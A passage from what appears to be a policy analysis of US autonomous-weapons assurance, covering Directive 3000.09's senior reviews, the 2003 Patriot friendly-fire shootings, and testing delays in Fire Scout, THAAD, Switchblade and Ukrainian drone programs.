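Staff shortages can also weaken the checks. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The division that helps teach these principles had filled only three of its ten authorised positions by February.

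Most of the ten teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles, and some projects were at an early stage. The projects also included surveillance and decision-making tools, so the survey isn't a sample of autonomous weapons. But an AI weapon under senior review can be fielded only if its use is consistent with the principles and it has a monitoring plan. A project that could not show both should fail the second review, unless the officials accept a checklist in place of evidence.

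### No known refusals

In March 2019, more than six years after the first version of the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that the department had not required any weapon to undergo the senior review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) contrasts that answer with the response after the 2023 update, when a spokesperson would not discuss the review of any particular weapon and gave no reason for that policy. Human Rights Watch (2023) reports that an official gave civil-society groups a similar reply in January 2023.

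The one hint of activity came in August 2023, when a senior Pentagon expert told DefenseScoop, "We have started that process", and added that the details were classified. The expert may have meant that a weapon was under review, or only that officials had begun to apply the new procedure, and gave no count of approvals or refusals.

Congress should know more than the public, because a law for fiscal year 2025 requires the secretary of defense to report to the defence committees each year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Committee members who say the review is too slow or too weak may have seen cases that outsiders have not.

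If the 2019 answer is right that no weapon had to enter the senior review in the directive's first six years, the review neither refused nor delayed one. It could have constrained fielding only by changing what people proposed. A developer might have kept a soldier in charge of choosing targets to avoid the two approvals, or dropped an idea because they mistakenly believed the directive banned it.

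That would be a real constraint, and it would leave no record of refusals. But the public record would look the same if no service had yet built a weapon that needed the review. Telling these cases apart would require knowing which proposals the services changed or abandoned because of the directive, and the Pentagon does not discuss those. The senior review so far therefore offers little support for the constraint argument and no more for the acceleration argument, since no weapon has entered the review and so no tool can have shortened it.

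The testing rules may have had more effect, since they also apply to exempt weapons. But their effect is hard to separate from that of the testing and legal requirements a weapon would have faced anyway.

If developers held back because they wrongly believed the weapons were banned, clearer rules could have led to earlier fielding without any new safety tool. The 2023 version added a flow chart of the decisions and a working group that tells the services whether a weapon needs the review. Advocates and experts told Breaking Defense that the changes would help developers and imposed no major new limits, even though the document had grown from 15 pages to 24.

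### The dispute over revising it

In its Pentagon budget request for fiscal year 2027, the administration sought to raise funding for the Defense Autonomous Working Group, which develops uncrewed vehicles and autonomous weapons, from $225 million to $55 billion. At a Senate hearing on the request, Joni Ernst, a Republican senator from Iowa, complained that the military was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate", Military Times reports.

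Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and therefore one of the approving officials, agreed that the policy "absolutely needs updating". He cited more capable technology, the threat from adversaries and lessons from the war with Iran. He expected the policy to change more often than in the past, and said it had to account for different levels of risk. Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan, thought Congress should help set the limits.

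The budget makes Ernst's complaint easy to understand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the services submit 40 new weapons a year, along with 80 variants of older ones that need fresh approval. Two reviews for each would make 240 reviews, or about one every working day, and the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman would take part in all of them. Reusable tools might produce the evidence on time, but these two officials would become the bottleneck. The Pentagon could hire more staff for them, let lower officials approve low-risk weapons, or exempt more weapons. Only hiring more staff would leave both the rules and the approving officials unchanged.

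The White House order of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, set a deadline of 3 September for revising the directive and requires a review every year after that. By autumn 2026 no public report of a revised directive had appeared. The Pentagon may have changed the directive without announcing it, but it would then have had to notify the defence committees within 30 days and explain its reasons.

The order does not specify whether the new rules should be stricter or looser. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and for rigorous testing of AI systems that are reliable and controllable. It also gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing and validating national security AI, which could matter more for reusable tools. Shared methods could make approval easier, although each program would still have to produce its own results.

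Some of the dispute is about definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating them rather than starting again, and describes a lack of agreement about what "autonomous weapons" means. A small change in wording could decide whether a weapon needs the senior review at all. For example, an officer might select a formation of twelve tanks, which then scatter among others before a drone arrives. The directive is unclear on whether the original twelve still count as a specific target group. If they do, the drone may need no senior approval; otherwise, it needs two rounds.

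*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for a wider definition that would also treat the targeting software behind a drone as a weapon system. This software combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. At present, software that only suggests targets to an officer can avoid the senior review because the officer still makes the selection. A wider definition could bring more of this software under review and create more assurance work, which would make tools that reduce the cost of testing more valuable.

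Official statements have not clarified the directive. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The directive does not require this, and it sets out how officials can approve fully autonomous weapons. The official may have been describing current practice. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that another official said in the same month that the department's AI technologies do not select or strike targets on their own. If that is true, few AI weapons would have needed the senior review yet.

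That may change. According to NDTV, the military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without releasing it publicly. The new text warns that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also envisages systems in which AI starts an action while a human monitors it. Under the current directive, such a weapon would need both senior approvals if used to attack, because the exemptions for supervised lethal weapons cover only defence.

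Congress could make some of the rules harder for the Pentagon to change. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would put some of the directive's testing procedures for fully autonomous weapons into law and require the department to report incidents involving such weapons, according to NOTUS. It would also forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without appropriate human judgement, but it does not specify what that means either. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, warned that a policy in this field can be out of date within six months. Horowitz, who led the work on the 2023 version of the directive, said he and his colleagues had designed it to adapt to new technology. He was less worried about a revision, because he expected the military to want reliable weapons, but he thought Congress could usefully protect the human role in decisions to use force.

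Yearly revisions could delay fielding or speed it up. A weapon that takes four years to go from formal development to fielding might pass its first review under one version of the directive and reach its second after several changes. If the testing rules had become stricter, the program would have to collect new evidence late in the schedule, when delays do the most damage. If the exemptions had grown, the weapon might no longer need the second review.

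## The Patriot missile system's friendly-fire shootings in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missiles shot down two allied jets and killed three airmen. The Patriot is an air-defence system that can find, classify and fire at targets with little human help. It had gone through formal testing, and official investigators published their main findings on both shootings, so the case is better evidence of whether the US military acts on known faults than the sparse record of Directive 3000.09. The directive did not yet exist in 2003, and even today it would probably exempt the Patriot from senior review as a supervised defensive weapon.

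### How a battery picked its targets

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and up to eight launchers. The Army designed it to fight aircraft, and the Pentagon spent $3 billion after the 1991 Gulf War to improve its defence against ballistic missiles, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the secretary of defense, reports that the batteries in Iraq were there to stop ballistic missiles and had no assigned role against aircraft. They could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

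A battery worked roughly like this:

1. The radar tracked an object and the computer followed its flight path.
2. The battery sent out a radio challenge. The identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment on a friendly aircraft was supposed to reply automatically.
3. The computer compared the flight path, and any missing reply, with stored criteria for each kind of threat. It then displayed a symbol for the threat that matched.
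4. In semi-automatic mode, a soldier decided whether to fire. In automatic mode, the battery fired by itself once the crew had brought it to ready status.

The Patriot meets the definition of a fully autonomous weapon in automatic mode, although its crew can still intervene. Semi-automatic mode falls outside the definition because a soldier must approve each engagement, but that approval adds little protection if the soldier knows only what the computer displays. The Defense Science Board called the operating protocol "largely automatic" and said the Army trained operators to trust the software. This approach would make sense under a heavy missile attack, when operators have no time to question each track. But in Iraq, the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties.

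With so few real targets, even a very accurate system produces a worrying share of false alarms. Suppose the computer recognises every missile and mistakes only one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile. Over the 30 days it would raise nine true alarms and about four false ones, so a crew that fired at every alarm would be firing at a friendly aircraft roughly three times in ten.

### The Tornado

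A Patriot missile hit a British Tornado at 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003 (22 March in London). The fullest public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force's inquiry. The aircraft was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait and had just begun its descent, at almost 18,000 feet. Both men aboard died instantly. The ministry's *Operations in Iraq* (2003) identifies them as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

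The Patriot's computer classified the descending Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile diving at the battery. Its classification criteria were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide. The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment did not reply, most likely because its power supply had failed without triggering a cockpit warning. The soldiers had about a minute to decide and fired, as the rules for self-defence allowed. If they had waited, the jet's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it.

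The battery was also waiting for its communications equipment to arrive from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery worked on its own, not that the weapon chose its own targets. With a wider view of the airspace, the crew would probably have recognised the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with broken IFF. The battery's isolation may explain why it lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although they would not have helped if the power failure disabled the Tornado's whole transponder.

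In American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command officials attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and said investigators had found no negligence by the Patriot crew. The British inquiry listed the transponder as only one of eight groups of contributory factors. Replacing it would not have changed the broad criteria, the battery's isolation or the crew's training.

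The Patriot's automatic classification, IFF and human operator were linked. The computer treated a missing IFF reply as evidence of a hostile missile, and the crew relied on the computer. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre 2016), a study for CNAS, nevertheless describes the accident as the simultaneous failure of three independent systems. If three independent safeguards each fail once in 100 times, all three fail together once in a million. If one failure makes each of the other two fail half the time, all three fail together once in 400. A hazard analysis that multiplied the three failure rates would badly underestimate this risk.

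### The F/A-18

On 24 March a US F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft, damaging the radar but hurting no one. Government Executive reported that the Patriot's crew had left the battery on automatic while they took cover.

On 2 April two Navy F/A-18s were flying back from central Iraq to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. An unverified user entry in Aviation Safety Network's *Accident McDonnell Douglas F/A-18C Hornet 164974, Thursday 3 April 2003* puts the shooting at 00:45 local time on 3 April, which would match the official date if that date is in Greenwich time. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's findings. A Patriot battery mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which recorded the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the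 front made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was coming towards it, and each report made everyone more confident in the others.

The command centre ordered the second battery to launch status, and two missiles left the launcher. Navy officials told the father of the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, that his son saw the flashes and tried to evade the missiles, but they destroyed his aircraft in less than ten seconds. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes Central Command's finding that soldiers violated the procedures for obtaining launch status. The published summary did not explain how they did so, or why trained crews mistook a jet for a much faster missile.

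Scharre gives a different account, based partly on correspondence with John Hawley, an Army researcher. After the Tornado was lost, the Army kept its Patriots on standby to prevent automatic firing. On 2 April the radar displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. An operator, not realising or remembering that the battery was in automatic mode, brought it to ready status to prepare for an engagement, and it fired. The interceptor may then have found White's jet with its own seeker.

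The two accounts disagree about whether the radar was tracking the jet or nothing, but they agree that the danger came from switching the battery to launch or ready status. If Scharre is right, keeping the battery on standby, the precaution adopted after the Tornado shooting, prevented it from firing unexpectedly but created a new hazard, because an order to get ready now had the effect of an order to fire. Hazard analysts would normally examine such a change before troops adopted it, but during the war they may have had only days to do so.

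### Work that might have caught the causes

Most of the causes correspond to a recognisable kind of assurance work.

| Cause | Work that might have caught it | Evidence of a warning before the war |
|---|---|---|
| Very broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles | A hazard analysis of which friendly flight paths meet them | None published |
| Unreliable IFF | Tests of every way the equipment can fail, and of the cockpit warning | Poor results in many exercises |
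| A battery without its data links | A check of communications before it could fire in self-defence | Joint tests in the early 1990s found communications problems |
| Crews who trusted the display | Drills with false alarms and friendly aircraft | Batteries repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training |
| Return routes that ignored Patriot positions | Joint planning by air and ground commands | None published |
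| Two batteries and a command centre sharing one mistake | Tests with several batteries in crowded airspace | Testers had been able to test only one battery at a time |

Before the 2003 war, the Patriot's newest version, PAC-3, had gone through operational testing. *Phased Array Tracking Radar Interception on Target (PATRIOT)/Medium Extended Air Defense System*, a later assessment by the Pentagon's test office, found PAC-3 effective against "a limited set of threats" but reported significant problems in both the test and the war. The testers had only one simulator for presenting a battery with artificial targets, so they could not study how batteries affect each other. The office wanted one or two more simulators, as well as tests during exercises with large numbers of different aircraft, sensors and weapons.

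A simulator of this kind is a reusable safety tool. A second one would probably have made the test more realistic without bringing PAC-3 into service any sooner, because the Army fielded the system without the missing tests. The Army also did not meet some of the flight-test objectives until 2004, after the war had begun. Those flights were about hitting missiles, so finishing them earlier would not have protected the Tornado.

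The Patriot passed its tests and still killed friendly airmen. The tests had not covered the conditions in which the system failed, so passing them was weak evidence of safety in those conditions. A sceptic about assurance could argue that the military spent time and money on tests that made no one safer, but the case supports broader tests. It is also a reason for officials not to treat a completed test program as sufficient evidence of safety.

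More trials alone would not have been enough. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in the coalition's 41,000 sorties, or one in 20,500. By the rule of three, testers would need about 61,500 sorties without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that the true rate was below that, which is 1.5 times as many as the coalition flew in the war. But a tester who suspected this fault could have flown one jet with its IFF switched off towards a lone battery and watched which symbol appeared. Hazard analysis is valuable here because testers can use it to choose which few flights to try.

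### Known weaknesses and nine intercepted missiles

The IFF problem was already known. An Army briefing quoted by Government Executive said exercises in the region had shown crews positively identifying too few aircraft, with "too many points of failure". After 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles, Patriot officers had also lost some of their skill at tracking aircraft. Philip Coyle, a former head of the Pentagon's test office, had reported in 1995 that the services' systems used different message formats and different methods of matching tracks. He said identifying friendly aircraft "clearly was not a priority" in developing the equipment.

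The Defense Science Board wrote that it "remains puzzled" that the weakness had never attracted enough support for a proper repair. Part of the reason may be that no single organization controlled all the equipment involved. The Army ran the batteries, but the transponders were in aircraft belonging to other services and countries, so the Patriot program could not have fixed them alone.

The Army also had a strong reason to use the Patriot, which was its only operational ground-based defence against ballistic missiles in a theatre of war where commanders feared chemical warheads. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) says that Patriots destroyed all nine missiles they engaged and undoubtedly saved many lives. Early claims about Patriots deserve some caution, since the military and the manufacturer claimed up to 80% success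 in 1991 and congressional auditors later found no more than four interceptions out of 47. The evidence for 2003 is much better, because the Defense Science Board used data from other sensors to count eight of the nine engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. It also found that none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

Leaving the Patriots at home would therefore probably have led to more deaths than it prevented. This is the wartime case from the earlier model, in which the owner fields the weapon at either level of risk. Better assurance could have made the Patriot safer without changing when troops received it. The constraint argument's third premise fails here, because exercises exposed a dangerous fault and officials neither fixed it nor restricted the weapon enough to contain it.

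The intercepted missiles do not justify every way the Army used the Patriot, though. Of the 11 engagements Scharre counts in the war, nine were against ballistic missiles and two hit the Tornado and the F/A-18. The Patriot therefore never destroyed a real anti-radiation missile under the self-defence rule that led to the deaths of the Tornado's crew. The rule may have deterred an attack, but the British inquiry thought its criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known Iraqi threat. The Army could have narrowed them and kept its defence against ballistic missiles. For a weapon that a military needs urgently, assurance may more realistically lead to a restriction on one mode of use than to a delay of the whole system.

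The defenders' argument is stronger in the F/A-18 case. The battery's crew believed they were stopping a ballistic missile, which was their main job, and a rule that made crews wait for more evidence might have let a real one through. Safeguards that don't require crews to wait, such as protected return corridors for aircraft, avoid that trade-off. The Defense Science Board recommended them along with better IFF and more operator control. According to Scharre, the Army has since corrected the problems in the system and in training that led to the shootings.

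### The same fault in every copy

Scharre is more concerned about faulty weapons that nobody can stop between attacks. He measures a weapon's risk by its chance of failing and its "damage potential", the harm it could do before a person corrects it. That harm depends on the weapon's ammunition, range and speed of attack, and on how long it takes someone to intervene.

He compares several weapons that could use the same sensor and software to attack radars. A HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. A Harpy drone searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours and can destroy one radar. A hypothetical reusable drone might search for up to 24 hours with several missiles. If the software mistakes friendly radars for hostile ones, the HARM will probably attack at most one of them, and its operator can then stop launching more missiles.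 The reusable drone could keep attacking until it ran out of missiles.

Identical software makes this worse, because a flaw in one weapon is probably present in every other weapon of the same type. Suppose an army has 100 drones. If each has an independent 1% chance of attacking friendly troops, the army should expect one bad drone. If instead there is a 1% chance that all 100 share a flaw that makes them attack friendly troops, the average is still one, but the army has either no bad drones or 100.

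The speed of the response then matters as much as the rate of failure:

expected wrongful attacks = number of weapons × wrongful attacks per weapon per hour × hours until someone stops them

If 60 batteries each wrongly fired at one aircraft a day, and commanders took six hours to notice and stop them all, the batteries would fire at 15 aircraft. Halving the response time would save as many aircraft as halving the failure rate.

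In Scharre's view, the Patriot shootings did not become a massacre because people, though they approved the first mistaken shot, realised what had happened and stopped the batteries from repeating it. A Patriot that nobody could halt might have shot down more aircraft, since many more jets would have flown home past batteries with the same criteria and unreliable friend-or-foe identification.

He adds that people vary so much that thousands of them are extremely unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. The F/A-18 shooting weakens this point because, by Central Command's account, crews at two batteries and a command centre all accepted the same false identification within seconds. Soldiers trained to trust identical software will tend to repeat its errors, and a second battery's agreement is weak confirmation if it runs the same program. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization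 of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, also warns that automation can leave supervisors less aware of what is happening and struggling to intervene in time.

Shared software also has an advantage that Scharre does not stress. A tester who finds a flaw in one copy has found it in all of them, and one correction can fix the whole fleet. Assurance before fielding is therefore worth more for identical autonomous weapons than for soldiers, who each have to learn separately.

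Scharre doubts that assurance can ever find every flaw. He cites Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that serious accidents are inevitable over time in complex, tightly coupled systems, where one failure quickly causes another. The F/A-18 shooting fits the theory fairly well, especially if stray interference started it. The Tornado shooting fits less well, because the IFF weakness was already known from exercises, and Scharre himself considers both the IFF failure and the crew's excessive trust preventable.

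Scharre's example of much better assurance is the space shuttle's software. NASA eliminated all known errors, but this took teams of engineers and a laborious process for about 500,000 lines of code. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines, and 0.1 to 0.5 after rigorous testing in the best cases. Even at those lower rates, 20 million lines would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Tools that automate part of NASA's process might bring larger programs closer to the shuttle's standard. However, a search for coding errors would not have caught the Patriot's broad criteria for identifying missiles, because the software applied them as written.

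Scharre prefers to combine automatic and human safeguards, as in the C-RAM gun system that protects US bases from rockets and mortar shells. Its software tracks friendly aircraft and marks the airspace around them as a no-fire zone. A soldier then checks that the target is a rocket or shell and that no friendly aircraft is in the way. Combining the two checks is safer than using either alone only if the soldier can notice an aircraft that the software has missed. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no way to do this.

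## Slow and fast testing: Fire Scout, THAAD, Switchblade and Ukraine's drones

The Army took Patriots to Iraq without the tests that might have exposed the danger to friendly aircraft, so those tests did not affect when soldiers received the weapon. The acceleration argument holds only if a military waits for its tests and would field the weapon sooner if they were shorter. The best-documented relevant programs are a reconnaissance helicopter, a missile-defence system and small drones, most of them flown by people. None closely resembles a robot that picks its own targets in a city, but each shows what a military did when testing was slow, went badly or left something out.

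### Testing's share of the cost

Testing accounts for 21% of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15% for guided weapons, according to *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment. The figures come from the research institute RAND. They measure cost and don't show how much of the schedule testing takes.

Suppose an aircraft costs $10 billion to develop, including $2.1 billion for testing. Some of the testing money pays for airframes that engineers load until they break, and for ground rigs that run while programmers are still writing the flight software. A tool that halves this work saves a lot of money but may not shorten the schedule. A final trial with a dozen soldiers and two vehicles, on the other hand, might cost less than 1% of the total but delay a program by six months if production can't start until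 the trial ends.

*Test and Evaluation Trends and Costs for Aircraft and Guided Weapons*, another RAND study (Fox, Boito and colleagues, 2004), found that test times and costs had grown largely in step with the complexity of the systems, so testing's share of development cost had barely changed. It reported that simulation and combined tests had proved useful in a variety of programs, but it could not isolate the effect of individual reforms. This mildly supports the premise that tools make assurance cheaper, but also suggests that greater complexity offsets much of the saving. However, the study is more than 20 years old and covers only aircraft and the guided weapons they launch.

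### Why programs run late

*Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2014), a report by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), examined 115 programs that had slipped by six months to 15 years. Most were delayed for more than one reason.

| Cause of delay | Programs affected, out of 115 |
|---|---|
| Faults that developmental or operational tests exposed | 87 |
| Funding, scheduling or management | 72 |
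| Manufacturing, software development or integration | 61 |
| Trouble with running the tests | 26 |

DOT&E blames delays on faults in the systems and calls it a misperception that testing delays programs, because trouble running the tests, such as a shortage of ships or targets, was never the only cause of a delay.

That is only partly right. Without the test, the program might have met its date with the fault still in the weapon. But the distinction is useful for judging tools. Software that shortens the tests themselves can reduce some of the trouble in the 26 programs, while a tool that finds faults earlier, when they are easier to repair, could help many of the 87.

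The office measured each delay against the program's own schedule, which already allowed time for testing. Three years of planned tests would not count as a delay if they ended on time. The study therefore doesn't show whether shorter tests would have brought these weapons into service earlier. It also leaves out programs that slipped by less than six months, so it doesn't show how often testers find serious faults without causing a longer delay.

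The office also had an interest in the result. The trade publication Inside Defense wrote that the briefing could help the office's supporters in Congress in an expected fight over its independence. The count of faults is still informative, because the office's interest doesn't change whether a weapon failed a flight test.

A program can also be counted as years late while troops are using the weapon, because DOT&E often measured delays to full-rate production, the decision to build a weapon in its full planned numbers. The newest Patriot was at least 17 years late in DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2018), although it had been used in combat in Iraq in 2003 and the Army had kept buying missiles for it. The Reaper drone was more than seven years late in the 2014 study, but aircraft deliveries continued unaffected. In fiscal year 2017 the Navy declared two airborne mine-hunting systems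 operational despite known shortcomings and unfinished operational tests. Faster testing in such programs leads to an earlier production decision, but may not get the weapon to its first unit any sooner.

### Fire Scout: deployments that delayed the tests

After an urgent request in 2011, the Navy gave Northrop Grumman a $262 million contract in 2012 for the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter for surveillance and help with targeting. The aircraft flew a year later, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019. Steckler describes six years of continuous development and of operational and safety assessments in between, so testing alone must have taken less than six years.

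Problems with the smaller MQ-8B, which came first in the same program, explain part of the wait. Its initial operational test was due in June 2008, but developmental testers found that it had a mission-affecting failure every 15.1 hours, when the requirement was at least 30. If such failures occur at random, an aircraft with that failure rate would complete about 72% of five-hour flights without one, compared with 85% for an aircraft that just meets the requirement. The MQ-8B also raised a false alarm every 48 minutes, when the requirement was at least four hours between false alarms. The developers had planned four major software versions but needed nine by 2011.

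The Navy then scheduled the operational test for September 2011 and missed that date too, partly because it had already deployed the aircraft. MQ-8Bs flew in Afghanistan from 2011 to 2014 and from ships off the Horn of Africa, and the deployed aircraft got priority for spare parts. In fiscal year 2014 the Navy cancelled the test and put the MQ-8B on its Littoral Combat Ships, a class of small warship. Fielding the aircraft had delayed the test, whereas the acceleration argument assumes that testing slows deployment.

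The Navy had chosen the same class of warship as the MQ-8C's main base, and DOT&E reports that a shortage of available ships delayed both fitting the aircraft to them and testing whole missions. DOT&E also records that testers assessed the MQ-8C from an airfield in California in November 2015. Its initial operational test ended on 29 June 2018, according to *U.S. Navy Completes 1st MQ-8C Fire Scout Operational Test at Sea* (Zotti, 2018). A reusable simulation could have prepared the crews while they waited, but it could not have replaced the ships needed for trials at sea.

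The Navy and DOT&E both judged the MQ-8C not operationally effective, not operationally suitable and not able to survive cyberattack, mainly because it was unreliable overall and a sensor performed poorly. Suitability covers whether a unit can both fly the aircraft and keep it working. The MQ-8C did stay in the air much longer than its predecessor, and its control link was reliable throughout the test. The Navy set up a "Tiger Team" to work on the deficiencies, according to Defense Daily's *DOT&E Reports MQ-8C Fire Scout Not Operationally Effective*.

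It still cleared the aircraft in the same year as that verdict. Several accidents in 2020 grounded the fleet for months. Reliability had been one of the testers' main complaints, but the same faults may not have caused the accidents. In August 2024 DOT&E found that a later version, built to search for ships, was still neither effective nor suitable, and that the original was no more secure against cyberattack than before. The Navy decided that year to give up the Fire Scout, after accepting 38 MQ-8Cs.

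Fire Scout therefore gives little support to either argument. Shorter tests would probably have saved the Navy a few months, but much of the delay came from repairs, a change of aircraft and a lack of ships. The tests found serious faults, and the Navy put the helicopter into limited service anyway. The tests did at least give officials an accurate warning, and they could have kept the aircraft out of operations until the repairs worked.

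### THAAD: six failures and a five-year redesign

THAAD, the Terminal High Altitude Area Defense system, shoots down ballistic missiles. Lockheed won the contract in 1992 and flight tests began in 1995. Early in the test program, the missile failed to intercept its target six times in a row, each time for a different reason. The causes included a contaminated battery, a connector that failed to come free when the booster separated, a steering system that tore away from its bracket, and a software error. Steckler reports that Lockheed later told Congress it had rushed development and had problems with quality control.

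Two later flights succeeded, but officials cancelled the rest and the test program stopped for five years while engineers redesigned the missile. Flights resumed in fiscal year 2006 and went largely well. This is the clearest case so far of testing that kept an unready weapon out of service. Officials acted on the faults that testers found, and the missile that eventually reached the Army was much better than the one that had failed.

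Testing also caused some of the delay. The agency that built the practice targets could not keep up with the flight schedule, and two target failures prevented THAAD flight tests in 2008 and 2009. Planners dropped three flights from the schedule, then had to add another. Ground tests revealed faults in the radar, the fire-control shelters and the missile's ignition system. According to DOT&E, the Army formally accepted the first two batteries in fiscal year 2012, ten years later than originally planned and two years later than the 2006 plan. It attached conditions because some tests and repairs were unfinished.

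Steckler says the first system was fielded in 2008. The two dates probably mark different events, with soldiers receiving equipment in 2008 and the Army accepting responsibility for it in 2012.

| | MQ-8C Fire Scout | THAAD |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | 2012 | 1992 |
| Start of flights | 2013 | 1995 |
| Repairs | Years of development between tests, with the predecessor's faults delaying the wider program | Five-year halt to redesign the missile |
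| Trouble with running the tests | Too few ships | Too few targets, and two that failed |
| Entry into service | Cleared in 2019 despite failing its operational test | First fielded in 2008, with conditional acceptance in fiscal year 2012 |
| Later record | Accidents in 2020, and a decision in 2024 to give it up | In use in the Middle East, with some failed tests after software upgrades |

Better test equipment, especially a dependable supply of targets, could have saved THAAD some time. But preparing each flight twice as fast would mainly have made the six failures happen sooner, and the missile would still have needed its redesign. Finding the faults before the first flight could have saved more time. A flight usually reveals only the first fault that ruins it, so a missile with six serious faults may need six flights to expose them. Ground inspectors might have found the contaminated battery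 and the weak bracket in the same week.

### Switchblade and the thousands of drones that Replicator promised

In 2023 the Pentagon announced the Replicator Initiative, which was supposed to deliver several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Schmidt and Guertin (2026) report in *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* that officials awarded contracts for prototype drones in as little as 110 days from the first concept, compared with the typical 12 to 18 months.

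Yet by the deadline in August 2025, Replicator had delivered only hundreds of drones. Most were Switchblades, which search for a target, dive at it and explode. Two officials involved told Steckler that bureaucracy was a main reason for the shortfall. Replicator had no budget line of its own and depended on money from the armed services, so it had to use their existing purchasing arrangements. One office managed the Switchblade's airframe and another its munition. American factories were also poorly equipped to build drones in large numbers. Shortening the tests would have done little to speed up deliveries, because testing was not what delayed them.

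Steckler writes that the Switchblade performed poorly in Ukraine because its limited initial testing had left it unprepared for sophisticated electronic warfare. Russian jammers can block satellite navigation and cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot. A Switchblade costs about $100,000, at least 100 times as much as most disposable drones in Ukraine, so troops can't make up for failures by launching dozens more.

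Finding a common fault like this takes far fewer trials than the 3,000 needed to show that a failure is rare. Testers could fly the drone towards a target while a jammer transmits, then increase the jammer's power until the drone can no longer determine its position or loses contact with its pilot. If jamming defeats half of all flights, five flights have a 97% chance of showing at least one failure.

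Both sides in Ukraine keep changing their jammers, so passing such a test one year would not have kept the Switchblade ready for the next. A reusable set of jamming tests would be more valuable than a single large trial. It is less certain that the results would have changed the purchase. A committee of the military branches chose the drones, and Steckler thinks the officers involved may have lacked technical expertise. Buyers will reject a weapon because of a weakness found in testing only if they understand the evidence and have something better to buy.

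US programs can move much faster than Replicator did. The LUCAS attack drone, a copy of an Iranian design, was in combat less than a year after its summer 2025 contract. Steckler attributes this speed to a small, specialised manufacturer and a low-cost design, not to a new way of testing.

### Two-week approvals in Ukraine

Before 2022, Ukraine took an average of one to two years to test and approve an uncrewed system, but it has since cut this to as little as two weeks. Manufacturers constantly change their designs during the war, so a drone that took two years to approve would often be obsolete by then. Of these cases, this is the best evidence that assurance can determine when a system is fielded.

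Ukraine's example is weaker evidence for safety tools, because it saved the time mostly by asking for less evidence before units receive a drone. Steckler explains that Ukraine put speed ahead of thoroughness. Soldiers find the remaining problems when they use the drones. "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it," one told Steckler about drones that fail at the front.

This works because most of the drones are cheap and a person flies them. Let the cost of finishing a weapon's tests in combat be:

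cost = failures before the unit stops using it × harm from each failure

A unit that loses 20 drones at $1,000 each before giving up on a model has spent $20,000 to learn that the model is bad. A formal trial might well cost more, and it would keep good drones from the front while it lasted. In a war for national survival, soldiers may also die because a useful weapon arrived too late.

For a fully autonomous weapon, both terms in the formula can be much larger. A piloted drone with a fault usually crashes or misses, and its pilot sees the picture go blank. An autonomous drone with a fault might successfully attack an ambulance or a vehicle from its own side. With no radio link, nobody may know what it hit. The unit would then record a completed mission or a lost drone, and launch the next one with the same software.

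The pilot is also one of the safeguards that make a short approval process tolerable. An analyst quoted by Steckler estimates that at least 80% of a drone mission's success depends on the pilot's skill. A pilot can correct for a bad motor or refuse to attack a doubtful target. Removing the pilot therefore adds assurance work, just as removing the safety driver from a robotic vehicle does.

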